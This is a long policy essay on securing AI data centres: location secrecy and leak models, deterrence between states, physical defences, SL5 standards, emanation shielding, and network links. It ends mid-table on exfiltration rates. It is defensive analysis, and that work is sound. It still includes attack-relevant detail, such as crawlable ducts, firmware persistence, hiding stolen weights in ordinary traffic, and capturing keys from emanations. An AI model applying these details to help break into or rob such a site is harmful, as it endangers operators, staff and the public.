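Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for an army's cipher in 1883. As translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. The key, a short secret shared by sender and receiver, must be easy to change at will. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it relied on a secret method that the enemy has discovered, it has to invent another.

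*Security Maxims*, a collection of rules of thumb, applies the principle to physical security by assuming that adversaries understand the hardware and strategies that protect a site. It adds the "Gossip Maxim" that people and organisations can't keep secrets.

A data centre's passwords, door codes and encryption keys are all keys in Kerckhoffs's sense, and an address can be one too. *dead drops and security through obscurity* describes spies who leave a package somewhere in a large public place and tell only the recipient where. Everyone knows the method, but it still works because the spies keep the spot secret and can choose another next time. The operator of a hidden data centre also relies on a secret location, but the address is a poor key because the operator can't change it.

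An operator should therefore plan as if attackers know the address. The research organisation RAND takes this approach to design in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which publicly describes how to build a data centre that protects AI models from the most capable states.

Secrecy may still be worth more to a building than to a cipher, because a good cipher stays unbroken even when the enemy knows how it works, whereas no building can survive every weapon. BCS's *A fresh look at a misunderstood concept* argues that obscurity can be useful as one layer of defence among several, and that the mistake is to rely on it alone.

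*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) examines when hiding information helps. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack (*Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). A hacker can attack a copy of a program thousands of times at home and learn from every failure, so hiding how the program works does little to protect it. A saboteur may get only one attempt at a building, so a secret floor plan or guard routine stays useful for longer. An address is more like the program, because a searcher can study permits and satellite images for years without alerting anyone.

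### A simple model of leaks

Suppose an address can leak in *n* independent ways, such as permits, suppliers, staff, satellite images and neighbours, and each has a chance *p* of revealing it in any year. The chance that the address is still secret after *T* years is

chance of secrecy = (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

If an address can leak in five independent ways, each with a 5% chance per year, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is 0.95^50, or about 8%. After 2.7 years, it is more likely than not to have leaked.

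| Ways to leak | Yearly chance of each | Still secret after 2 years | Still secret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 5% | 66% | 13% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 98% | 90% |

Closing one of the five routes helps only a little. To have a 90% chance of keeping the address secret for ten years, the operator would have to limit every route to about one leak every 500 years.

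The 5% yearly chance of a leak per route is only an illustration, and real leaks are not independent. One organisation usually manages all the routes, so a company that is careless with its permits is probably careless with its suppliers too. Suppose half of all operators face a yearly chance of 1% per route and the other half 9%. The average is still 5%, but the careful operators have a 61% chance of keeping an address secret for ten years, and the careless ones have a 1% chance. Across both groups, 31% of addresses would stay secret, compared with 8% if every operator faced the same 5% chance.

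Other kinds of dependence reduce the protection that secrecy gives. The formula ignores the fact that several clues can together reveal an address that none would reveal alone. A single leak can also expose the addresses of all a company's sites, as the Atlas leak did to Amazon.

The risk also changes over time, because builders, planning officials and neighbours learn most about a site during construction. If each of the five routes has a 15% yearly chance of leaking during two years of building and a 2.5% yearly chance for the next eight, the average is still 5%. The chance that the address is still secret after ten years hardly changes, at 7%, but the chance that it is still secret when the site opens is 20%, compared with 60% at a constant 5% rate.

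A project in Florida shows how hard it is to block every way of finding a data centre. State law lets some development projects stay confidential for one to two years, and DC Blox used it for a 10 MW data centre in Palm Coast where undersea internet cables will come ashore. According to FlaglerLive's *Records Reveal Some Details as Construction Starts On Scaled Down Data Center*, the project went by the names "Project Orchid" and "Parakeet Gumbo", and the city refused for months to release its records. But DC Blox had revealed its plans two years earlier at public meetings in neighbouring Flagler Beach, where it needed permission to run cables.

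### Counting the people who know

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models leaks by counting the people who know a secret instead of the routes by which it could get out. Grimes wanted to test whether plots such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. If each of *N* people has a chance *q* of exposing the secret in a year, and the group stays the same size, the chance of no leak in *T* years is roughly (1 − *q*)^(*NT*).

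Grimes estimated *q* from three real conspiracies that came to light, including the NSA's Prism surveillance programme. He deliberately overestimated how many people knew and how long they kept quiet, and arrived at about four in a million, according to the University of Oxford.

About 3,000 people worked on the Stargate Abilene site. At Grimes's rate, a group that size would have an 89% chance of keeping a secret for ten years, compared with 8% in the five-route example. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but at the same rate, 1,000 people would have a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. The chance of a leak within ten years would reach 50% with about 17,000 people.

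The Dutch website Kloptdatwel points out that Grimes counts only leaks by insiders, whether deliberate or accidental. He leaves out discovery by outsiders, so his results make secrets look safer than they are. This matters a great deal for data centres, which outsiders can find through images and records. His choice of cases has the opposite effect, because all three had to be conspiracies that had already been exposed.

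Construction workers are also unlike the staff of a surveillance programme, who have security clearances and can go to prison for talking. If each of 3,000 workers had a 1 in 4,300 chance each year of revealing the site to someone who mattered, there would be about a 50% chance of a leak within a year. That rate is nearly 60 times Grimes's, but it still seems low for people who may mention their job to friends.

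Actual projects have mostly stayed secret for one or two years. Trenton, Ohio, agreed in spring 2024 to sell 140 acres for an Amazon data centre, but most residents didn't find out until autumn 2025, according to WVXU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). In nearby Wilmington, more than a dozen officials signed non-disclosure agreements for "Project Apollo", a $4 billion Amazon campus. WCPO's *'We don’t want to live here anymore'* quotes a lawyer for the neighbours who says the city knew about the project for close to a year before the public did. These officials kept the secret well, but the developers still needed public decisions before they could build. These examples exclude projects that are still secret, so they can't show how long the best-kept secrets last.

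### What secrecy is good for

Secrecy makes an attacker spend time and money searching. Commercial trackers had found fewer than half of the data centres Amazon used in 2023, so a vandal or thief working from their lists would have missed the rest. Few vandals or thieves would spend months reading permits to find another site.

A government at war can make that effort. *AI Sovereignty* draws a parallel with the Cold War, when the superpowers kept target lists of airfields and missile silos, and says it is plausible that states will target clusters of military data centres in the same way. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* cites a Reuters report that a Ukrainian drone strike on 8 October started a fire and stopped work at a Russian data centre that housed two of Yandex's AI supercomputers. As in the Gulf, the attacker had no difficulty finding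 a large commercial site.

Secrecy also gives an operator time, and it works best when the address only needs to stay secret briefly. In the five-route example, an address has a 90% chance of staying secret for five months, about the length of a long training run. The operator could use those months to finish the run or to complete the site's physical defences before anyone tests them.

### Hiding the building, the tenant or the room

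If a company rents part of a shared data centre, its name is easier to hide than the building. The building needs permits and power lines, but the tenant's name may appear only in a private lease. Rented space probably accounts for most of the Amazon sites that public listings missed.

Secrecy gives much less protection to a campus with a single tenant. Reporters or residents often learned the company's name within months of noticing the site, and only a few companies can fill a gigawatt data centre. If there are five plausible tenants, a random guess has a one in five chance of being right.

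A tenant can also move when its lease ends, so its location is closer to a key it can change. It can quickly copy model weights to another building, although moving the thousands of chips that run the model is slow and expensive. But Shah and Feldman warn that a shared building may also contain a spy.

The room that holds the weights should be the easiest to hide. Satellites can't see it, public records seldom describe it, and the operator can move the weights to another hall without telling outsiders. The NSA's room in San Francisco began operating in 2003 and stayed secret until 2006, when a technician's evidence about it became public. This is only one case, and an ordinary company might be worse at keeping a room secret than an intelligence agency.

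Hiding which room holds particular machines protects mainly against thieves and saboteurs who need to reach them. It does little against a drone, which can stop the whole building by destroying the power supply. Hiding the tenant's identity likewise helps only against attackers who care whose computers they hit. An operator that fears theft should put more effort into hiding the room than the address, while one that fears air attack gains more from keeping copies elsewhere.

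### Should rival states be able to find each other's computing?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that peace may depend on AI powers being unable to hide their computing. They expect that if one state came close to sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project out of fear, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none should dare to seek such control. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

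The threat works only if each side can find the other's projects and reach them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that they can, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. They also want states to accept inspections and to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In their view, a race between hidden and heavily protected projects would lead to panic.

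Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, does not consider the threat credible. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia for a moment of danger that nobody can define. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that either country would strike the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons.

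Dispersed computing further weakens the threat of sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could conceal sites, spread training across several, or move it elsewhere after an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

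Abecassis also says the plan is circular. Its supporters say the threat of attack would force a rival to accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. He would rather draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor.

A rival that finds a data centre still does not know what the centre is being used for. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and begin sabotage. They could also miss a real breakthrough that came from a better algorithm and needed no unusual building.

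Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their doctrine. They add that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

The threat's credibility depends on the target. Epoch AI's public catalogue covers about 46% of the world's AI computing, so an attacker who destroyed every site in it would still leave roughly half. Mazarr is right that an attacker therefore could not hope to destroy a whole country's computing. But a single frontier training run may depend on only a few very large sites, and the Gulf strikes showed that damaged data centres can stay offline for more than six months. The threat is believable against such a run, provided the attacker knows which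 sites matter and will risk a war.

Better security could make this balance more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. He takes the idea from the Cold War, when each side knew that enough of the other's nuclear weapons would survive to strike back. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War and want to make the AI industry more resilient. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) would add a public warning that the United States will respond to attacks on American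 AI with measures such as sanctions.

Hiding is the weakest part of Mazarr's plan. Missile submarines stay hidden because they keep moving, which a data centre cannot do. Concealment also undermines his other aim of reassuring rivals, since a rival that finds an unexplained cluster has less reason to believe a promise of restraint. Spare capacity at several known sites would offer much the same protection without raising that suspicion.

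### Who else is kept in the dark?

Hiding a site from attackers may also hide it from the people who would have to rescue its staff. In June 2026 a fire chief in Norwich Township, Ohio, complained that firefighters could not see critical planning information for a fuel-cell power plant serving an Amazon data centre. FireRescue1's *‘Trade secrets’ limit Ohio first responders' access to Amazon data center* (2026) reports that the chief blamed a state law that speeds up private power projects. In a survey by the CPSE Center for Innovation, 68% of fire chiefs expected data centres to change how their departments plan, according to FireRescue1's *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies* (2026).

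Deutsche Telekom takes a more open approach at Biere in Germany, where its subsidiary T-Systems runs about 100,000 servers. In a fire, an automatic system can flood a server room with nitrogen within four seconds, and the fire brigade then has to clear the room. The local volunteers train for this regularly and need breathing equipment, according to the company's *How to extinguish a Data Center without deleting data* (2022). A crew unaware of the system could walk into air with too little oxygen or ruin the servers with water.

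Police face similar problems. Police1 argues that police and operators should settle beforehand who can let officers in during an emergency and who knows which outside services depend on the site. Neighbours lose the chance to object while a plan can still change. Fifteen neighbours sued the city of Wilmington, and Amazon later joined the case.

In 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security wanted regulators to keep reports of network failures secret because it feared the reports would give terrorists a "virtual road map". Schneier objected in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004) that secrecy usually adds only a false sense of security.

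### Confidential disclosure

An operator can tell a limited group of people about a site without publishing its address. Under the leak model, this often reduces the chance of secrecy only slightly. If the five existing routes leave an 8% chance that the address stays secret for ten years, telling a fire brigade with a 1% yearly chance of leaking it lowers that to 7%. The drop is larger for a very well-kept secret. An address with a 90% chance of staying secret for ten years would have an 82% chance once the brigade knew.

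Telling each group only what it needs to know limits the damage from any one leak. Firefighters have to know about fuel, batteries, gas systems and entrances, but not whose model runs inside. A treaty inspector needs to know about the chips and how they are used, while residents mostly want figures for noise, water and power.

A central register would be more dangerous, because a single theft could expose every site on it. Local brigades could avoid this risk by keeping only the plans for their own area, but a national body would still need some kind of list to check that operators had declared everything. ARI (2026) recommends that the US president designate AI as critical infrastructure, which could clarify what agency should keep and protect such a list.

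Disclosure to a treaty body is harder, because the inspectors may come from the country that the operator most fears. A rival could use the list that proves a state has no hidden clusters to choose targets. Supporters of MAIM would accept this, since they want rivals to be able to threaten each other's projects. A state that wants inspection without giving rivals its addresses would have to trust an international body to keep them from its member states, or build sites that can survive an attack even when their locations are known.

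## How is a known site protected physically?

When attackers know where a data centre is, its operator has to be able to stop them at the site. Much of the published method for doing this comes from nuclear security. The operator tries to deter attackers by making the site look too difficult to attack, detect those who come anyway, delay them with barriers and respond with guards. According to training slides in Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013), deterrence is hard to measure and some attackers will ignore it. The other three steps therefore have to work without it.

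### Why barriers count only after the alarm

Suppose an intruder needs nine minutes to get through the fence, the wall and the inner door to the servers. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm with six minutes left, guards who are four minutes away arrive two minutes before the intruder reaches the servers. If the only sensor is on the inner door, the alarm comes with three minutes left, and the same guards arrive a minute too late.

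The guards arrive in time only if

time to check the alarm + time for guards to arrive < time the intruder still needs

A stronger fence would not help in the second case. Even if it took half an hour to cut, the guards would not learn of the intruder until the intruder reached the inner door. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Facility Characterization* counts any delay before detection only as deterrence.

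Someone also has to check that an alarm is real before the guards set out. In the first case, if control-room staff took three minutes to check the cameras, they would use up the two spare minutes and the guards would arrive too late. Frequent false alarms also make staff more likely to dismiss a real one.

Extra sensors near the servers can't make up for weak ones at the fence. Suppose the fence sensor detects 90% of intruders and the door sensor independently detects 95%. Together they detect 99.5%, but the guards can reach intruders in time only if the fence sensor detects them. Oak Ridge multiplies the chance that guards arrive in time by the chance that they win the confrontation, so guards who win 80% of the time would stop 72% of intruders.

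An intruder will look for the weakest route, so Sandia advises making every route equally slow and equally likely to raise an alarm. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, warns that some ventilation ducts and wastewater pipes at data centres are big enough for a person to get through, and recommends grilles and cages. Someone inside could also pass material out of a secure area through a smaller duct unless it is covered with mesh. Operators should also lock and monitor the covers of cable pits, which they often overlook.

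Spies call for a different defence from robbers or saboteurs. They want to go unnoticed and may have plenty of time, so slowing them down achieves little. Against spies, NPSA recommends putting barriers, access controls and detection as close as possible to whatever the operator most wants to protect. This also helps against insiders, who can walk through the outer gate with a valid pass.

### From the site to the rack

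Physical protection starts with the choice of site. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) recommends that security staff help make that choice before the company buys or leases the site, and that they consider the threats, the neighbours and the local law. Their early involvement matters because builders can add cameras later, but they can't move a public road that runs too close to the transformers or shorten the distance to the nearest police station.

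Fences and vehicle barriers at the edge of the site keep people out. They also force attackers onto predictable routes, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), which makes it easier to place sensors and guards. But some of what a data centre depends on lies beyond its fence, and Barnett and Wilson, in *Changing hybrid threat to data centres*, tell operators to consider the supplies of power, water and telecommunications as well. They cite the 2025 intrusion at RAF Brize Norton, a British air base, where intruders used fairly simple methods to reach strategically important assets.

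The entrance to a sensitive area often has an access control vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. It is meant to stop people from slipping in behind an employee. Inside a colocation facility, a metal cage usually separates one tenant's racks from the next. Tenants can also install their own sensors around a rack, room or hall, as NPSA's *Data Centre Security* suggests. They then don't have to wait for the landlord to report an intrusion.

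Some operators never let anyone work alone near the most sensitive machines. If 1% of staff would help a thief, only about one in 10,000 randomly chosen pairs would consist of two people willing to do so. A foreign intelligence service could improve those odds by recruiting two colleagues who work together, so operators should change the pairs regularly.

Threats can also reach people at home. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data centre, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). An attacker trying to enter a site would gain more by threatening an employee with access than an official, and the site's locks and cameras do not protect that employee's family.

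### Security Level 5

How much physical protection a site needs depends on who might attack it. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal an AI developer's model weights and defined five levels of security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
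| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

An SL5 attacker might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could withstand such an attacker and still make full use of frontier AI. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo doubts that companies will build one without government support, because they bear only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts their models, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Nevo proposes starting with small government-backed sites that run finished models, then building full-scale ones for tens of billions of dollars.

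The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre firms, published its first draft standard in March 2026. It wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nobody can rebuild a data centre or design a new chip in six months, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) starts with construction, hardware and staff vetting, which companies have to plan years ahead. IAPS likewise found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some measures are only possible at the outset.

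For the building itself, the draft borrows from the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building that meets US standards for handling highly classified information. Thiergart and colleagues adapt these standards, which are set out in a government directive called ICD 705, for private companies. Model weights and related secrets take the place of classified information, and the company's own vetting replaces a government security clearance. The company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the building meets the standard, instead of a government agency.

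Self-certification seems the weakest of these changes, because the officer works for a company that loses money every day the building is idle. Thiergart and colleagues list self-certification among their open questions.

The draft divides sites into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any machine that can reach the protected information over a network must be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, though it can be in the same building. If a researcher in a San Francisco office can use the protected network, that office therefore needs the same construction as the data centre.

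The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require them. Every entrance has a mantrap. When an alarm sounds, guards have five minutes to respond if secret material is in the open and 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A server can't be locked in a container while it runs a model, so the five-minute limit seems the right one for a data hall. A police officer 8 km away, driving at 100 km per hour, would take nearly five minutes just to reach the gate. According to Police1, dispatchers will send whichever officer is available, who may not know why the building matters. A site would probably need its own guards to meet the standard.

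Only staff with the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. The two-person rule could add a lot of labour at a large site. At the rate of interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about 48 times a day. If a third of those faults needed an hour's work in the hall, the repairs would take 32 hours of labour a day in pairs, instead of 16 with technicians working alone.

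Vetting staff is harder for a company than for a government. At the upper levels, the company interviews candidates and their referees, then monitors staff closely, but laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be good enough against a hostile state. Nevo suggests changing employment law where necessary, as the United States has done for nuclear plants.

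### Signals that leave the building

A spy can sometimes learn something from a computer without touching it. Changing currents in chips and cables give off radio waves, and the power a machine draws varies slightly with the work it is doing. Fans and electrical components make sounds, and hot parts give off infrared radiation. These signals can all carry information. TEMPEST is the government name for spying on them and for the standards that guard against it.

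Encryption keys are more at risk than model weights because they are much smaller. A receiver that picked up 1,000 useful bits a second would need about 250 years to collect a terabyte of weights, but only a quarter of a second to collect a 256-bit key. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights could then use the key to decrypt them. IAPS believes today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Chip companies keep their designs secret, so independent researchers have trouble checking this.

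The main defence against radio signals is shielding, usually a metal enclosure around the equipment or the room. Engineers measure its effect in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power to a tenth. A 100-decibel shield would let through one ten-billionth of the power. Distance helps too, because a radio signal's power in open air falls with the square of the distance. A spy at a fence 100 metres from the racks receives a hundredth of the power they would at 10 metres. But distance alone would reduce the power as much as a 100-decibel shield only if the spy moved from 1 metre away to 100 km away.

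Even with shielding, signals can leave along the power cables. Filters can remove the rapid variations that carry information while letting the slow alternation of mains electricity through. Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power equipment for this purpose and ban all wireless devices from Red Zones.

Such measures are practical for a secure office, but nobody has settled how to apply them to a building that draws hundreds of megawatts. At 100 kW per rack, 200 MW of computing fills 2,000 racks. Each rack needs electricity, coolant and fibre, and every cable or pipe has to pass through the shield without letting signals out. The operator could shield each rack separately, using 2,000 enclosures, or shield whole halls and filter the tens of megawatts of power going into each one.

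Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks for the machines that handle protected models. They have not decided how strong the shielding should be, whether those machines need their own racks, rooms or buildings, or how to separate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share. The size of the site might help the defender, because thousands of machines could mask one another's signals. But chips that train a model together do similar work at the same time, so their signals might add up instead.

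### Drones and missiles

Fences and guards offer little protection against drones and missiles. The operator has to rely on someone to shoot the weapon down, build a site that can survive a hit, or have another site ready to take over.

Technology companies have no air defences of their own, as CSIS points out, and no intelligence service comparable to a government's to warn them. They depend largely on governments, which also have to defend cities and air bases with a limited number of interceptors. The UAE's defences did not stop the drones that hit two of Amazon's sites in March 2026.

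Concrete walls around transformers and generators can protect them from fragments and perhaps from a small drone, but not from a direct hit by a large missile. Burying the servers offers more protection, but their heat still has to reach the surface. An attacker could shut down the data centre by destroying the cooling equipment and power lines above ground, even if the chips and data below survived.

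Spreading out the outdoor equipment may be more useful. If a site needs eight cooling plants and has ten, well separated, an attacker has to destroy three before the site loses any computing. Spare parts stored off site shorten repairs. Buying them after an attack could take a long time, since developers already wait at least a year for large generators. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that a shortage of transformer steel or copper would hit civilian data centres and military networks together, because both use the same commercial equipment. Nevo suggests a national reserve of critical AI components, similar to the US oil reserve.

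### Copies in distant places

Relying on a single location is risky even without an enemy. In March 2021, a fire at the French company OVHcloud's Strasbourg campus destroyed one of the four data centres there and damaged another, according to *Data Centre Security*, British guidance for owners. War on the Rocks reports that the fire took about 3.6 million websites offline. Customers whose only backup was in the next building had little protection.

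After the Gulf strikes, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread data centres over a wider area. This can create legal problems, because a copy stored in another country comes under that country's laws. In Russia, for example, the security service can demand data from whoever stores it and forbid them to tell the owner. Brookings argues that governments should decide which AI assets can go in which countries, and on what conditions, before companies have built too much to change course.

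Extra copies protect a model's weights from destruction but make theft easier. Encryption reduces this conflict for backups, because a site that only stores a backup doesn't need the key, unlike a site that has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The developer can split the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to unlock the weights, and store one part at each of three sites with a copy of the encrypted weights.

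The last row of the table adds a split key to the earlier example, in which an adversary attacks every site with an independent 10% chance of success at each.

| Arrangement | Chance of stealing usable weights | Chance of destroying them |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 10% | 10% |
| Three sites, each with usable weights | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three sites, any two needed | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Splitting the key is safer against both dangers than using a single site, but it works only for stored copies, not for sites that run the model. Developers also have to protect checkpoints, the portable copies of the unfinished model that a training system saves regularly so that a long run can restart after a fault.

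### What the bunker walls did not stop

CyberBunker was a hosting business whose customers included online drug markets. It operated from a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, in western Germany, that reached five storeys underground. In September 2019 about 650 police officers took part in a raid, arresting several suspects at a restaurant in the town and seizing hundreds of servers from the bunker. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted the operator and seven others.

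The bunker might have withstood a bomb, but its operators still had to leave it sometimes, and they could not lawfully use it to resist a search. Its thick walls therefore gave them little protection against police with time and a warrant. The site also depended on outside cables, which the authorities could have cut. A law-abiding AI company is just as exposed to the government of the country where it builds, although strong walls can protect it from burglars and perhaps foreign saboteurs.

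### Gaps in the standards

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the most widely used security standards and concluded that none was designed for training AI. They work well for ordinary data centres, but outside classified sites they rarely require enough protection against emanations, and they do not adequately cover checkpoints. They also lack agreed terms for incidents such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run. Until a dedicated standard exists, companies have to treat an AI site as an ordinary data centre or write their own rules.

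The think tank recommends adding AI requirements to an existing standard. The SL5 draft does this by building on a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has also drafted guidance specifically for AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

Physical protection has received less attention from governments than hacking. In the CSIS analysis *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) argues that policymakers need to consider the buildings as well as the data. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the American rules as a web of state and industry regulations and calls for a single federal framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants AI designated as critical infrastructure, with the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA,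 in charge of the sector's cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

### What governments require

Britain designated its data infrastructure as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. NPSA makes recommendations on fences, ducts and doors. In the European Union, data centre operators may have to manage cybersecurity risks and report incidents under the NIS2 law, according to Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks*.

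WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the US government can review foreign investments in data centres and some property deals near military bases, and that it restricts exports of advanced chips and some transfers of sensitive data. These rules mostly concern who owns a site and who can use what is inside, rather than how the site is physically protected.

A law that Congress passed with the 2024 defence budget requires the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, to set minimum protections for federal data centres against intruders, power failures and natural disasters. Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them* objects that the law doesn't mention electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion or special weapon that can damage electronics over a wide area.

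The strictest construction rules apply to classified information. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered every SCIF in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be ready for similar construction around the same time, but the Director's order doesn't cover a private company's model weights unless the government classifies them.

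## How is the network of a sensitive site protected?

A hacker can attack a data centre from another continent without knowing its street address, so hiding the building does little to protect its network. Keeping its IP addresses secret also gives little protection, because automated programs constantly scan the internet for machines that respond. By Kerckhoffs's principle, an operator should plan for an attacker who knows the building's location, its IP addresses and the design of its defences.

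### The ways in

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written for NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. Customers and outside data enter through the access zone, administrators run the site from the management zone, and the chips and the stored data each have their own zone. The table lists connections that an attacker could use to reach these zones, and also covers the control systems for power and cooling.

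| Way in | Why the operator needs it | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer traffic | To receive questions and send answers | Overload the service, trick the model or imitate it |
| Data transfers | To collect training data and share results | Slip in corrupted data or copy files out |
| Remote administration | To monitor, restart and repair servers | Take control of the machines |
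| Suppliers' connections | To get updates and technical support | Reach many customers through one supplier |
| Power and cooling controls | To keep the machines running | Shut the site down |
| Links to other data centres | To train one model at several sites | Intercept or alter the traffic |

Customer traffic is hard to filter because an attacker can do harm with requests that look ordinary. In a distillation attack, for example, the attacker doesn't have to break into anything, but asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers.

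Remote administration gives an intruder more power. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the machine from elsewhere. The controller can also change the firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. Altered firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and new disks, so Guo and Tomlinson rank it among the most significant threats. A large site would struggle to run without these controllers, because its hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly.

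Attackers can enter a site's network through a supplier's software, without breaking into the site. In December 2022, attackers targeted users of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, through a malicious add-on called torchtriton.

### Power and cooling controls

In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the shops had to throw food away, according to WilmerHale. A similar attack on a data centre's cooling could force it to shut down, because a rack that uses 100 kW can't run for long without cooling. It would not give the attackers the model weights.

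WilmerHale recommends separate networks for power, cooling, building controls, door locks and cameras, fire safety, offices and tenants. That way, an intruder who tricks an office worker into revealing a password still has no route to the chillers. The firm also recommends keeping suppliers' remote access switched off by default. When a supplier needs to log in, the operator should approve the session, limit its length and record it.

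Network separation requires the operator to buy and maintain more equipment, and a supplier's engineer may have to drive to the site to fix a fault that would have taken ten minutes online. Staff under pressure to restore the cooling may plug in a temporary connection and forget to remove it. WilmerHale advises operators to test whether the site can run safely with no suppliers or outside connections, which would also show how much it depends on them.

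Spare equipment is less useful if it all comes from the same maker. A site with two cooling plants can survive a breakdown in one, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the firmware they share can stop both at once.

US agencies warn that state-backed hackers are already entering critical infrastructure networks so they can cause disruption in a future crisis. An operator therefore has to search for intruders who have not yet disrupted anything, as well as keep new ones out.

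### One-way links

A firewall filters traffic between networks, but it depends on software and settings that an intruder might change. A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot be sent back even if an intruder changes the software.

The right direction for a one-way link depends on what the operator wants to protect. An outward link from the cooling controls lets engineers elsewhere watch the temperatures, but nobody can use it to send a command. An inward link to a store of model weights can deliver new data but can't carry the weights out. It can also deliver a malicious file, so somebody has to check incoming data.

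The main drawback of a diode is that the receiver can't confirm that data has arrived, so the sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting data, and important files may still go missing. A single diode also can't support a chatbot, which has to receive questions and return answers. The operator can add a second diode to send the answers out, but the model's weights could leave through it too.

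### How narrow should the exit be?

An operator can make theft slow by limiting how much data leaves each second. The time needed to copy a model is

time = size of the model in bits ÷ speed of the exit in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The last column of the table assumes that the thief hides the stolen data in ordinary traffic and can use only 1% of the exit's capacity without attracting attention.

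| Speed of the exit | Time to copy one terabyte | Time using 1% of the exit |
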